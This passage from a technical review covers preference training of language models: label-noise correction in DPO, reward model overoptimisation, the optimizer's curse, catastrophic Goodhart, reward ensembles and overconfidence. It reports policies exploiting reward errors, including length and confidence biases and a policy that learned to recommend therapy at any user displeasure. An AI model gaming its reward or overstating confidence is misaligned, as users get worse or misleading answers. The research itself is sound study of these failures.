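These results are hard to reconcile with those of Djuhera and colleagues, who removed the pairs that FsfairX ranked opposite to their labels. Qi and colleagues trained almost exclusively on pairs that their own selection model ranked opposite to the labels, yet both groups reported gains. The two ranking models come from the same research project, and both groups trained Llama 3.1 8B models that had been through similar fine-tuning. However, Djuhera and colleagues tested mostly on questions with correct answers, while Qi and colleagues relied mostly on a language model's judgment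 of chat responses. Neither group checked how many of the contradicted labels were wrong.

Chittepu and colleagues found a related trade-off. When they gave every pair equal representation, the policy ranked the most test pairs correctly. When stronger preferences appeared more often, it ranked fewer pairs correctly but wrote better responses. Their explanation is that a policy can gain accuracy on weak preferences while losing accuracy on strong ones. Ranking more of the difficult pairs correctly is therefore not always worth the lost accuracy on clear ones.

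### Correcting only the likely label errors

A more selective approach tries to work out which labels are wrong. In Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, every pair has a reliability w, the probability that its label passes on the true preference and not its opposite. The model gives the observed label the probability

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

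With w at 1 this is ordinary DPO. At ½ the label teaches the policy nothing, and at 0 the method reverses it. The pair's weight in the gradient becomes

(2w − 1) · p(1 − p) / [w · p + (1 − w)(1 − p)]

Slight doubt about a label greatly reduces a pair's weight when the label contradicts a confident prediction. At a margin of −4, lowering w from 1 to 0.9 cuts the weight from 0.98 to 0.12. The contradiction is much more likely to come from a flipped label, which has a 10% chance, than from a rater really preferring the response labelled as preferred, which has a 2% chance. The weight of an undecided pair falls only from 0.50 to 0.40.

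If the reliabilities could vary freely, the method could account for any contradiction between the model and a label by adjusting them. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the reliability w at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set threshold. They first train with ordinary DPO to get usable margins, then alternate between updating the reliabilities and training the policy. Because margins grow during training, they divide each margin by a measure of the margins' typical spread before comparing it with the threshold.

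They tested the method in simulations and on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In both cases they flipped some labels themselves, so they knew which ones the method should find. For the simulation results below, they flipped only clear preferences. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, uses a pair's margin to estimate whether the label is right, reversed or a tie. The mean-shift method gives each comparison its own correction term.

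| Test and method | Flipped labels detected | Unflipped labels flagged by mistake | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Reliability-Weighted DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Simulation, PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Simulation, mean-shift | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| Language model, Reliability-Weighted DPO | 30–31% | 11–13% | 24–50% |

The method detected flipped labels very well in the simulation but poorly on the language model, where it missed more than two thirds of them. When 10% of labels were flipped, about three quarters of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. Some of these may already have been wrong in UltraFeedback, so the true rate of false alarms could be lower. FocalPO has no threshold and reduces the weight of every pair that the model ranks opposite to its label, which must include many pairs with correct labels.

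The policies still produced good responses. A recent reward model scored their responses against those of a policy trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good.

| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
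| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing did worse than DPO and robust DPO did better, which is consistent with the two methods moving the best margins in opposite directions. Reliability-Weighted DPO and PLC-DPO both beat DPO trained on clean labels, even when 30% of their own training labels were flipped.

Finding the wrong labels cannot fully explain why these methods improve on DPO. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped pairs. For Reliability-Weighted DPO, the share was 26–51%, about twice what chance would give. For PLC-DPO, it was equal to the flip rate, so the corrections were no better targeted than random ones. Yet the two methods had practically the same win rates. Both also improved on DPO when no labels were flipped, so some of the benefit probably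 comes from softening the training signal in general.

### Telling a hard pair from a mislabelled one

One label is often not enough to tell whether the policy or the rater made the mistake, even with a perfect model of people's preferences. Luo and colleagues prove that when correct and flipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|M|), where M is the true margin. The error rate is 27% at a margin of 1 and 2% at a margin of 4. Identifying every flipped label in a large dataset would require margins that grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size, reaching about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

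In practice most labels are right, so a label that contradicts the model is less likely to be an error. If random errors flip 10% of labels and the model's probabilities are correct, Bayes' rule gives the chance that such a label is an error.

| Implicit margin | Chance that the label is an error | Chance that it is a real minority choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23% | 77% |
| −2 | 45% | 55% |
| −4 | 86% | 14% |

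A label error becomes the more likely explanation only at large margins. But this calculation assumes that the model's confidence is justified. If a policy confidently preferred the false account of the US election, the same calculation would assign an 86% chance of error to the label, even though the label correctly favours the honest answer. Any method that relies on the policy's own margins can therefore ignore correct labels when the policy is confidently wrong.

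Evidence from outside the policy is therefore more informative. New raters can judge the same pair without seeing the original label. Suppose 90% of people would choose the labelled response if the pair is hard but correctly labelled, and 10% would if the label is wrong. One new vote then shifts the odds between these explanations ninefold, and three votes that agree shift them 729-fold. If the new votes split evenly, people disagree about the pair, and training should not push for a large margin in either direction. Asking people how strong their preference is, as Chittepu and colleagues propose, could also help to separate near ties from clear cases.

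More votes do not help when most raters would miss the same factual error. For the election question, someone has to look up the number of electors. Tests can settle many disputes about code, and a worked solution can settle a mathematical one. Checking with a second reward model takes less work but gives weaker evidence, because that model may make the same mistake.

Tracking a pair's loss as training improves can also help distinguish a hard pair from a mislabelled one. If the label is right but hard to learn, a larger model or more data on related questions should lower the loss, even when the pair is left out of training. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern on responses with factual errors. If the label is wrong, the loss should stay high or rise as the model improves. The loss on a contested pair can behave similarly, so this test works best alongside repeated votes.

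An experiment could settle the question for a whole dataset. It would take the pairs that a policy ranks most confidently against their labels, and train otherwise identical policies with those labels kept, removed or reversed. If most of the labels are wrong, reversing them should give the best policy and keeping them the worst. If they are right and learnable, the order should be the opposite. If removal works best, the pairs are probably contested or too hard for the model. The filtering study by Djuhera and colleagues compared only keeping and removing, so it cannot distinguish a wrong label from a right one that the model failed to learn.

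## What happens when a policy is optimised against reward errors

Any procedure that favours responses with high scores also favours responses whose scores are higher than their quality warrants. The simplest such procedure, best-of-n sampling, involves no training. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

### Why the winner is worse than its score

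Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.5 on average. Quality accounts for half of the variance in scores, so on average it makes up half of any given score. The highest-scoring response is therefore only about 1.25 better than an average response.

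*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when quality and reward error are independent normal variables with mean 0, a response's expected quality is its score multiplied by quality's share of the score's variance. The table applies this rule to different numbers of responses.

| Responses per prompt | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Quality if the scores had no error |
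|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Halving every score makes the forecast accurate. The best of 16 then scores 1.25 and is 1.25 better than average. But halving doesn't change the order of the scores, so the same response still ranks first. An error-free reward model would have picked a response with a quality of 1.77. Rescaling can't close that 0.52 gap, and neither can temperature scaling or any other correction that preserves the order of the scores.

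Decision theorists call this overestimate the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best. The overestimate grows if the system keeps only changes that appear to help. Suppose each proposed change makes the system worse by 1 unit and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The average error is zero across all proposed changes, but 1.53 across those the system accepts.

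### Halving the reward is the same as doubling β

Policy training weighs the reward against the KL penalty, so the size of the scores matters. If every reward is halved, the objective becomes

average of r/2 − β · KL = ½ · (average of r − 2β · KL)

Halving the reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, because multiplying the whole objective by ½ doesn't change which policy maximises it.

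In the example with normal variables, the optimal policy can be calculated exactly. With β = 1 and the original scores, it raises the average score by 2 and the average quality by 1, at a KL divergence of 1. With the halved scores, it raises average quality by only 0.5, but the divergence is 0.25. If β is the amount of quality worth giving up to avoid one unit of divergence, the original scores give a net benefit of 1 − 1 = 0 and the halved scores give 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is the highest possible. Correcting the scale therefore makes β set the intended trade-off between quality and divergence.

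Developers rarely know the right value of β in advance, however, and normally choose it by trying several. Someone who has tuned β to uncorrected scores has unknowingly made the correction already. Some developers use little or no penalty. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their experiments. Without a penalty, halving the rewards only makes the training signal smaller, and Gao and colleagues point out that the widely used optimiser Adam is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

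### Corrections that change which response wins

Calibration can change which response is chosen when different kinds of response need different corrections. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among both familiar and unfamiliar responses, while the score's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar responses and 2 on unfamiliar ones. By Gao and colleagues' rule, a familiar response should keep 80% of its score and an unfamiliar one 20%. A familiar response that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1.6, and an unfamiliar one that scores 3 has an expected quality of 0.6, so the correction reverses their ranking.

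A correction that differs only between prompts can affect policy training, but not best-of-n sampling, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. Suppose a score gap of 2 is right for mathematical problems but should be 0.5 for questions of taste. With β at 1 and a reference model that gives both responses the same probability, a gap of 2 makes the higher-scored response 7.4 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 0.5 makes it 1.6 times as likely. The corrected policy therefore keeps more variety on questions of taste. Changing β can't reproduce this correction, because a single value of β applies to both kinds of prompt.

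In principle, scores can be immune to the optimizer's curse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a score equal to the expected quality of each response given all the comparisons collected. In the paper's model, the average score of any policy that relies only on those comparisons equals its average quality, however strongly the policy favours high scores. Halving achieves this in the first example because the error has the same variance for every response. Calculating such a score for real text would require knowing how quality and error vary across everything a language model might write.

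Ordinary calibration is a much weaker property, because pairs with similar score gaps may include familiar and unfamiliar responses that need opposite corrections.

### Scores outside the tested range

A calibration test on ordinary samples can also miss the responses that optimisation will find. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. A test on 1,000 pairs would contain about two such responses. Even if the reward model ranked both pairs wrongly with complete confidence, the ECE would change by no more than 0.002.

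The best of 16 responses would have the flaw less than 2% of the time. The best of 1,000 would have it 63% of the time, assuming that the flaw is always enough to win. Policy training could produce the flaw even more often, reaching 96% for the optimal policy if β is 1 and all other responses score the same.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar result for models used to choose treatments. It describes a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on data with randomly assigned treatments. Optimisation selects the most extreme treatment, where the model predicts its highest outcome but the real outcome is zero. The model's average error is small because few data points lie near that treatment.

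Bai and colleagues trusted their calibrated scores only within the range they had tested, and policy training tends to push scores out of that range. To examine this, they split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies on one model's scores and used the other model only to check the results. The two models' scores were close at first but began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples, with the model used for training giving the policy the higher average score. The scores diverged less with larger reward models.

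Some divergence is expected even when the policy is still improving. In the best-of-16 example, a second reward model with independent errors would give the winner an average score of 1.25, half the score from the first. The check is less reliable when the two models share errors. If half the error variance were shared, the second model's average score would be about 1.9, although the winner's average quality would still be 1.25. Bai and colleagues call their experiment inconclusive for this reason.

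Crowdworkers also compared policies from different stages of training, which avoids the problem of shared errors. The policies improved considerably, but by less than the scores predicted. In an earlier stage of the project, some policies had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Scores on prompts that tested harmlessness had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, but scores on ordinary requests for help were still well within it, so a check of the overall average could have missed this.

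Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh comparisons help by training two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons came only from early models, and the other was an even mixture that included responses from models already trained for high scores. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation begins when further gains in the learned reward stop giving people more of what they want, or give them less. Gao and colleagues carried out the first systematic measurements in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments of every policy would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled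 by the gold model. They then optimised responses for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

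The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

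The gold model's labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score, even when the difference was tiny, so the smaller models learned score gaps of the wrong size. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues calibrated the smaller models' scores by rescaling them to fit the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs. The paper's curves show the rescaled scores, and the gold score still turns downwards.

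Random error can't explain that downturn. In the example with normal variables, quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) concludes that picking the highest of several normal variables accounts for the shortfall in true reward but not for its later decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

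They also estimated the value of collecting new comparisons during optimisation, as Bai and colleagues did. If the constants stay the same and each round covers an equal distance, k rounds raise the final gold score by b · d · log k. The gain comes entirely from the term that describes the decline.

DPO shows the same pattern, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to GPT-4-judged win rates for policies trained with DPO and related methods. The formula fitted about as well as a simple quadratic curve in d, so its exact form matters less than the rise and fall in win rate. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

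Training a reward model on more comparisons brings diminishing gains. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the number of responses per prompt that gave the highest gold score. This highest score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter. The trend persisted when randomness in the labelling made a third of the labels disagree with the gold model's ranking.

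Their theory also limits how far a policy should move. In their model, the achievable gain is at most proportional to the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, the comparisons give no information to justify moving further.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty may not protect against occasional, very large reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes reward errors by their tails, meaning how quickly the chance of an error shrinks as its size grows. The chance shrinks at least exponentially for a light tail, such as that of the normal distribution, and more slowly for a heavy tail.

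Suppose a policy produces a response whose reward is at least 1,000 points too high once in every 1,000 responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward rises by about 1, while its typical quality stays the same. If the reference model's chance of an error above t is 1/t², it produces such responses once in a million, and raising that rate to once in 1,000 requires a KL divergence of only 0.006. If the chance is e^(−t), such responses are far rarer, and raising their rate to once in 1,000 requires a KL divergence of 0.99.

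In the heavy-tailed case, the divergence needed to exploit the errors approaches zero as they become larger and rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence from the reference model, yet are no better than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Dividing all scores by a constant doesn't help, because a heavy-tailed error remains heavy-tailed at any scale. Limiting the reward to a fixed range does rule out this particular failure.

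If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, reducing β improves the optimal policy without limit. The independence assumption is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on quality, and in the false answer about the US election, the same details make the response both persuasive and wrong.

One study looked for heavy tails in two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. The score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. The study also searched for token sequences that would get an unusually high score from Starling 7B-alpha. If a policy used the best one in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence would be about 13, while its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. For these models, exploiting rare errors in this way would increase reward too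 little to justify the KL divergence.

Both models are old and fairly small, and random sampling rarely reaches the far tail. The light tails also describe the whole score rather than the error alone, so a heavy-tailed error is unlikely but possible. Over-optimisation can happen even with light tails, because ordinary biases towards length or a confident tone can do damage without any enormous score.

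### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still be of little use for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training also requires the scores of the policy's likely responses to differ enough. They call the variance of those scores the reward variance. If the policy nearly always writes responses that score between 2.00 and 2.01, it receives almost no signal about which to favour, even if they are ranked correctly.

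Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying all scores by a constant also changes the variance, so they put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of response pairs written by the policy. Another kept the true reward's exact order but reduced the differences in reward between responses. They then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters using each reward model.

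| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Reward model trained only on other responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True order, with smaller differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small reward differences improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, policies trained on learned models stopped improving on the true reward sooner and could begin to get worse.

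The true reward and its compressed version rank all responses identically and differ only in the size of the gaps between rewards, which is what calibration concerns. But the experiment doesn't show that better calibration speeds up training, because exaggerated gaps between the policy's usual responses can raise the reward variance just as justified ones can.

A reward model's accuracy on other models' responses poorly predicted how well it would train a policy. Reward models that were accurate on those responses but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to improve the policy slowly and cause over-optimisation. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's responses may give nearly equal scores to another's.

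Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem. It uses only the order of the scores, so with a perfectly accurate reward model it always picks the best response available, however small the differences in score are.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

An uncertainty penalty is a correction that differs between responses, so it can change which response wins. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models. Mean optimisation uses the average score, and worst-case optimisation uses the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses

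average score − λ · variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose four of five reward models give response A a score of 3, but the fifth gives it 8. All five give response B a score of 3.5.

| | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A has the higher average because of a single high score, but B ranks higher under both cautious methods. The lowest score is meaningful only if all members use the same scale, because a member that scored everything far lower than the others would always supply the minimum.

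Coste and colleagues ran the same kind of gold-model experiment as Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, which were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

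In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ways of combining the scores beat the average result of a single reward model. They raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still eventually declined under mean optimisation, but not under either cautious method.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation on their own and prevented it completely with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the ensemble members' scores during training with noisy labels. It grew to about 2.5 times its initial value under mean optimisation, but rose by only about 20% with the uncertainty penalty. Under mean optimisation, the policy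 had evidently moved towards responses that only some of the members overrated.

Ensembles with four or five members worked about equally well, and the exact size of the penalty mattered little. To avoid the computation needed to run several reward models, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) examines uncertainty estimates that work with a single one.

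#### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of several finished responses. In one kind of ensemble, the members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In the other, they also differed in the seed used for pretraining. Both kinds did better than individual reward models, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better than the others. Neither kind eliminated the exploitation of reward errors, because some errors appeared in every member.

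When all members of the ensemble overrate a response equally, as they might with the false answer about the election, the cautious methods can't correct the error because they rely on disagreement between members. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because responses the members disagree on lose their advantage while those they all overrate keep it, which leaves the policy with the errors that the members share.

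The best-of-16 example shows how much an ensemble can gain by averaging. Suppose half of each model's error variance is shared across the ensemble and half is independent.

| Reward used to pick the best of 16 | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.25 |
| Average of five | 1.40 |
| Average of infinitely many | 1.44 |
| No error | 1.77 |

An ensemble of five reward models achieves most of the improvement possible with an ensemble of any size, but it recovers less than a third of the quality lost to reward error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for policy training: when the models share a bias, adding more leads to the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward.

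Different pretraining helps because it makes some of the errors independent. It can't remove errors that come from the labels, since all members learn from the same comparisons.

### Does better calibration produce better policies?

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 appear to connect a reward model's calibration to the quality of the trained policy. Most studies measure calibration only on fixed pairs. Others improve the reward in several ways at once, which makes the effect of calibration hard to isolate.

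*CleanRM* (2026) corrects for wrong labels when training reward models. Policies trained on the corrected rewards had higher safety scores than those trained on uncorrected ones. On one safety test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.29 without correction, 0.40 with an existing correction method, and about 80% above the uncorrected score with CleanRM's own method. Correcting labels changes rankings as well as confidence, so these gains aren't evidence about calibration alone.

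In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the reward is a learned model's prediction of the results of real runs. One version of this model stayed fixed during policy training, while the other was updated several times with the results of new runs. After 96 steps, the fixed version overestimated the reward by about 2.0 and the updated one by 0.85. After another update and 32 more steps, the updated version's overestimate fell to 0.17. The paper calls these updates calibration, but unlike rescaling alone, each one adds new information about the responses the policy now produces.

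Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematical problems, using the probability that a final answer is correct as the reward. This probability came from a model that their company, FuturixAI, built to choose between listed options. They trained a second policy with an ordinary judge that used the same 27-billion-parameter language model and the same calibration procedure, but took its probabilities from next-token predictions. The calibration data were 1,024 labelled answers from other language models.

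| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH500 test | ECE on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI's model | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Correct answers | 76.9% | – |

With FuturixAI's model as the reward, the calibration error was about half as large, but the policy was only 1.3 points more accurate. The 95% confidence interval for that difference in accuracy runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, and each reward had only one training run, so Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which reward trains a better policy. FuturixAI's model also ranked the answers better. When only one of eight answers was correct, it put that answer first 59% of the time, against 52% for the ordinary judge, so even a clear difference between the policies could have come from better ranking rather than better calibration.

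The training method helps explain why halving the calibration error had so little effect. Agnihotri and Kapoor used GRPO, which samples a group of eight answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. An error that lowers all eight scores equally cancels out. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so better judgment of correctness could hardly help. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes any difference in scale between prompts. Agnihotri and Kapoor omitted this step so that the size of the gaps between calibrated scores would affect training.

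A second experiment shows that calibration can fail when the problems change. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems that it had mostly failed before training. FuturixAI's model had been slightly underconfident on the full set of problems, but on the hard ones it gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were. The reward in this experiment also included partial credit for sound steps. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 when the reward was based on known answers. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, against 75.3% when trained with the known answers, a difference that may be due to chance.

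The two calibration parameters were fitted on answers to problems of mixed difficulty. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting them on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which should lower the inflated probabilities without changing how the answers rank by estimated correctness.

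## How preference training changes a model's confidence in its own answers

Preference training can improve a policy's answers but make it harder to tell which ones are wrong. Studies measure at least three different things as confidence, and the size of the effect depends on which one they measure.

### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks how many electors choose the US president, and a policy answers "270" with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

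| Quantity | Example | Calibrated if |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's preference probability | People have an 80% chance of preferring this reply to one that admits not knowing | People choose such replies 80% of the time |
| Policy's answer probability | The policy gives "270" a probability of 60% | 60% of answers with this probability are correct |
| Stated confidence | "9 out of 10" | 90% of answers with this statement are correct |

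One measure of a model's confidence can be calibrated when another is not. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions, assigns a probability of 60% to each answer, and gets 60 right. Its answer probabilities are calibrated, but if it states a confidence of 9 out of 10 every time, its stated confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

Even a calibrated reward model can cause this overconfidence. Suppose 80% of people prefer the version of an answer that states high confidence, whether or not the answer is right. A reward model that predicts 80% is then calibrated. But if β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either version, the optimal policy is about a million (4^10) times as likely to state high confidence as low.

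Answer probability is also hard to measure because a policy can word the same answer in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the answer's total probability. Researchers therefore use multiple-choice labels, average over tokens, or ask the policy whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked four models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two of the models had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. These two gave a range of ratings. The other two were versions of the same models trained further with reinforcement learning or DPO, and they gave mostly high ratings.

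To look for a cause, Leng and colleagues took about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, added an instruction to state a confidence level, and appended a line to each response with a random number, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). A good reward model should favour the high number on a good response and the low number on a bad one.

| Test | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8B reward model | Tulu-2-7B DPO policy |
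|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response beats rejected one, no confidence line | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| High number beats low number on the same chosen response | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| High number beats low number on the same rejected response | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Rejected response with a high number beats chosen response with a low one | 59% | 52% | 36% |

The two reward models favoured the response with the high number almost regardless of quality. For ArmoRM, swapping the numbers raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 8% to 59%. The DPO policy's implicit reward was less biased, but it too barely distinguished chosen from rejected responses.

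Some of the rejected responses may be correct, so a high confidence score would be appropriate for them. Preference datasets also rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models were evaluating text unlike most of their training data. Still, the result resembles the penalty that Fein and colleagues found for hedged answers.

### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues then modified proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, in two ways. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the existing reward model on responses with high and low numbers attached, using the loss

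−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

After this training, the Llama-3-8B reward model favoured the high number on 38% of rejected responses, down from 94%, and on 64% of chosen responses, down from 97%. Its accuracy on responses without numbers hardly changed.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the remaining text to get r, and calculates

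adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − running average) · (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 2. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 4 if it states full confidence and 2 if it states none. A response that scores 1 gets 0 and 2 respectively.

Neither method directly rewards the model for stating an accurate confidence. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so it is always highest at full confidence or none, whereas a reward based on the Brier score is highest when s equals the true probability. PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, although Bradley-Terry training doesn't put the scores for different prompts on a common level. If all responses to a prompt score low, the model would therefore get a higher reward for stating no confidence, even when its answer is correct.

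The table shows average results over six test sets, on which the models reasoned step by step before answering. The third row is a control in which the model was prompted to state its confidence during PPO training, but the reward model was uncorrected.

| Method | Llama-3-8B ECE | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Mistral-7B ECE | Mistral-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.35 | 58.3% | 0.34 | 61.8% |
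| PPO | 0.30 | 64.4% | 0.34 | 63.4% |
| PPO with confidence requested | 0.35 | 63.9% | 0.33 | 63.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 66.1% | 0.27 | 63.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 65.8% | 0.30 | 64.3% |

Leng and colleagues also tested direct answers without reasoning, which brings the total to 24 comparisons. PPO-C had a lower ECE than PPO in all 24, and PPO-M did in 23, with similar accuracy. The remaining calibration errors are large.

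Ordinary PPO raised the ECE in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, although the paper describes it as harming calibration. The ECE can fall even when a model becomes more confident, if its accuracy rises by more than its confidence. On school mathematics problems with reasoning, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average stated confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%.

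The control shows the reward model's bias more directly. On one counting task, the Llama model's accuracy was 66.3%, its ECE was 0.337, and its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The ECE equals the error rate, which is what one would see if the model stated full confidence every time. PPO-M, which used the same prompts with the corrected reward model, had an ECE of 0.286 on that task.

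### Why preference training sharpens answer probabilities

The confidence a model states depends on which statements training rewards, but the training objective can also distort the model's answer probabilities, even if no response mentions confidence. Supervised training minimises log loss, which is lowest when the answer probabilities are accurate.

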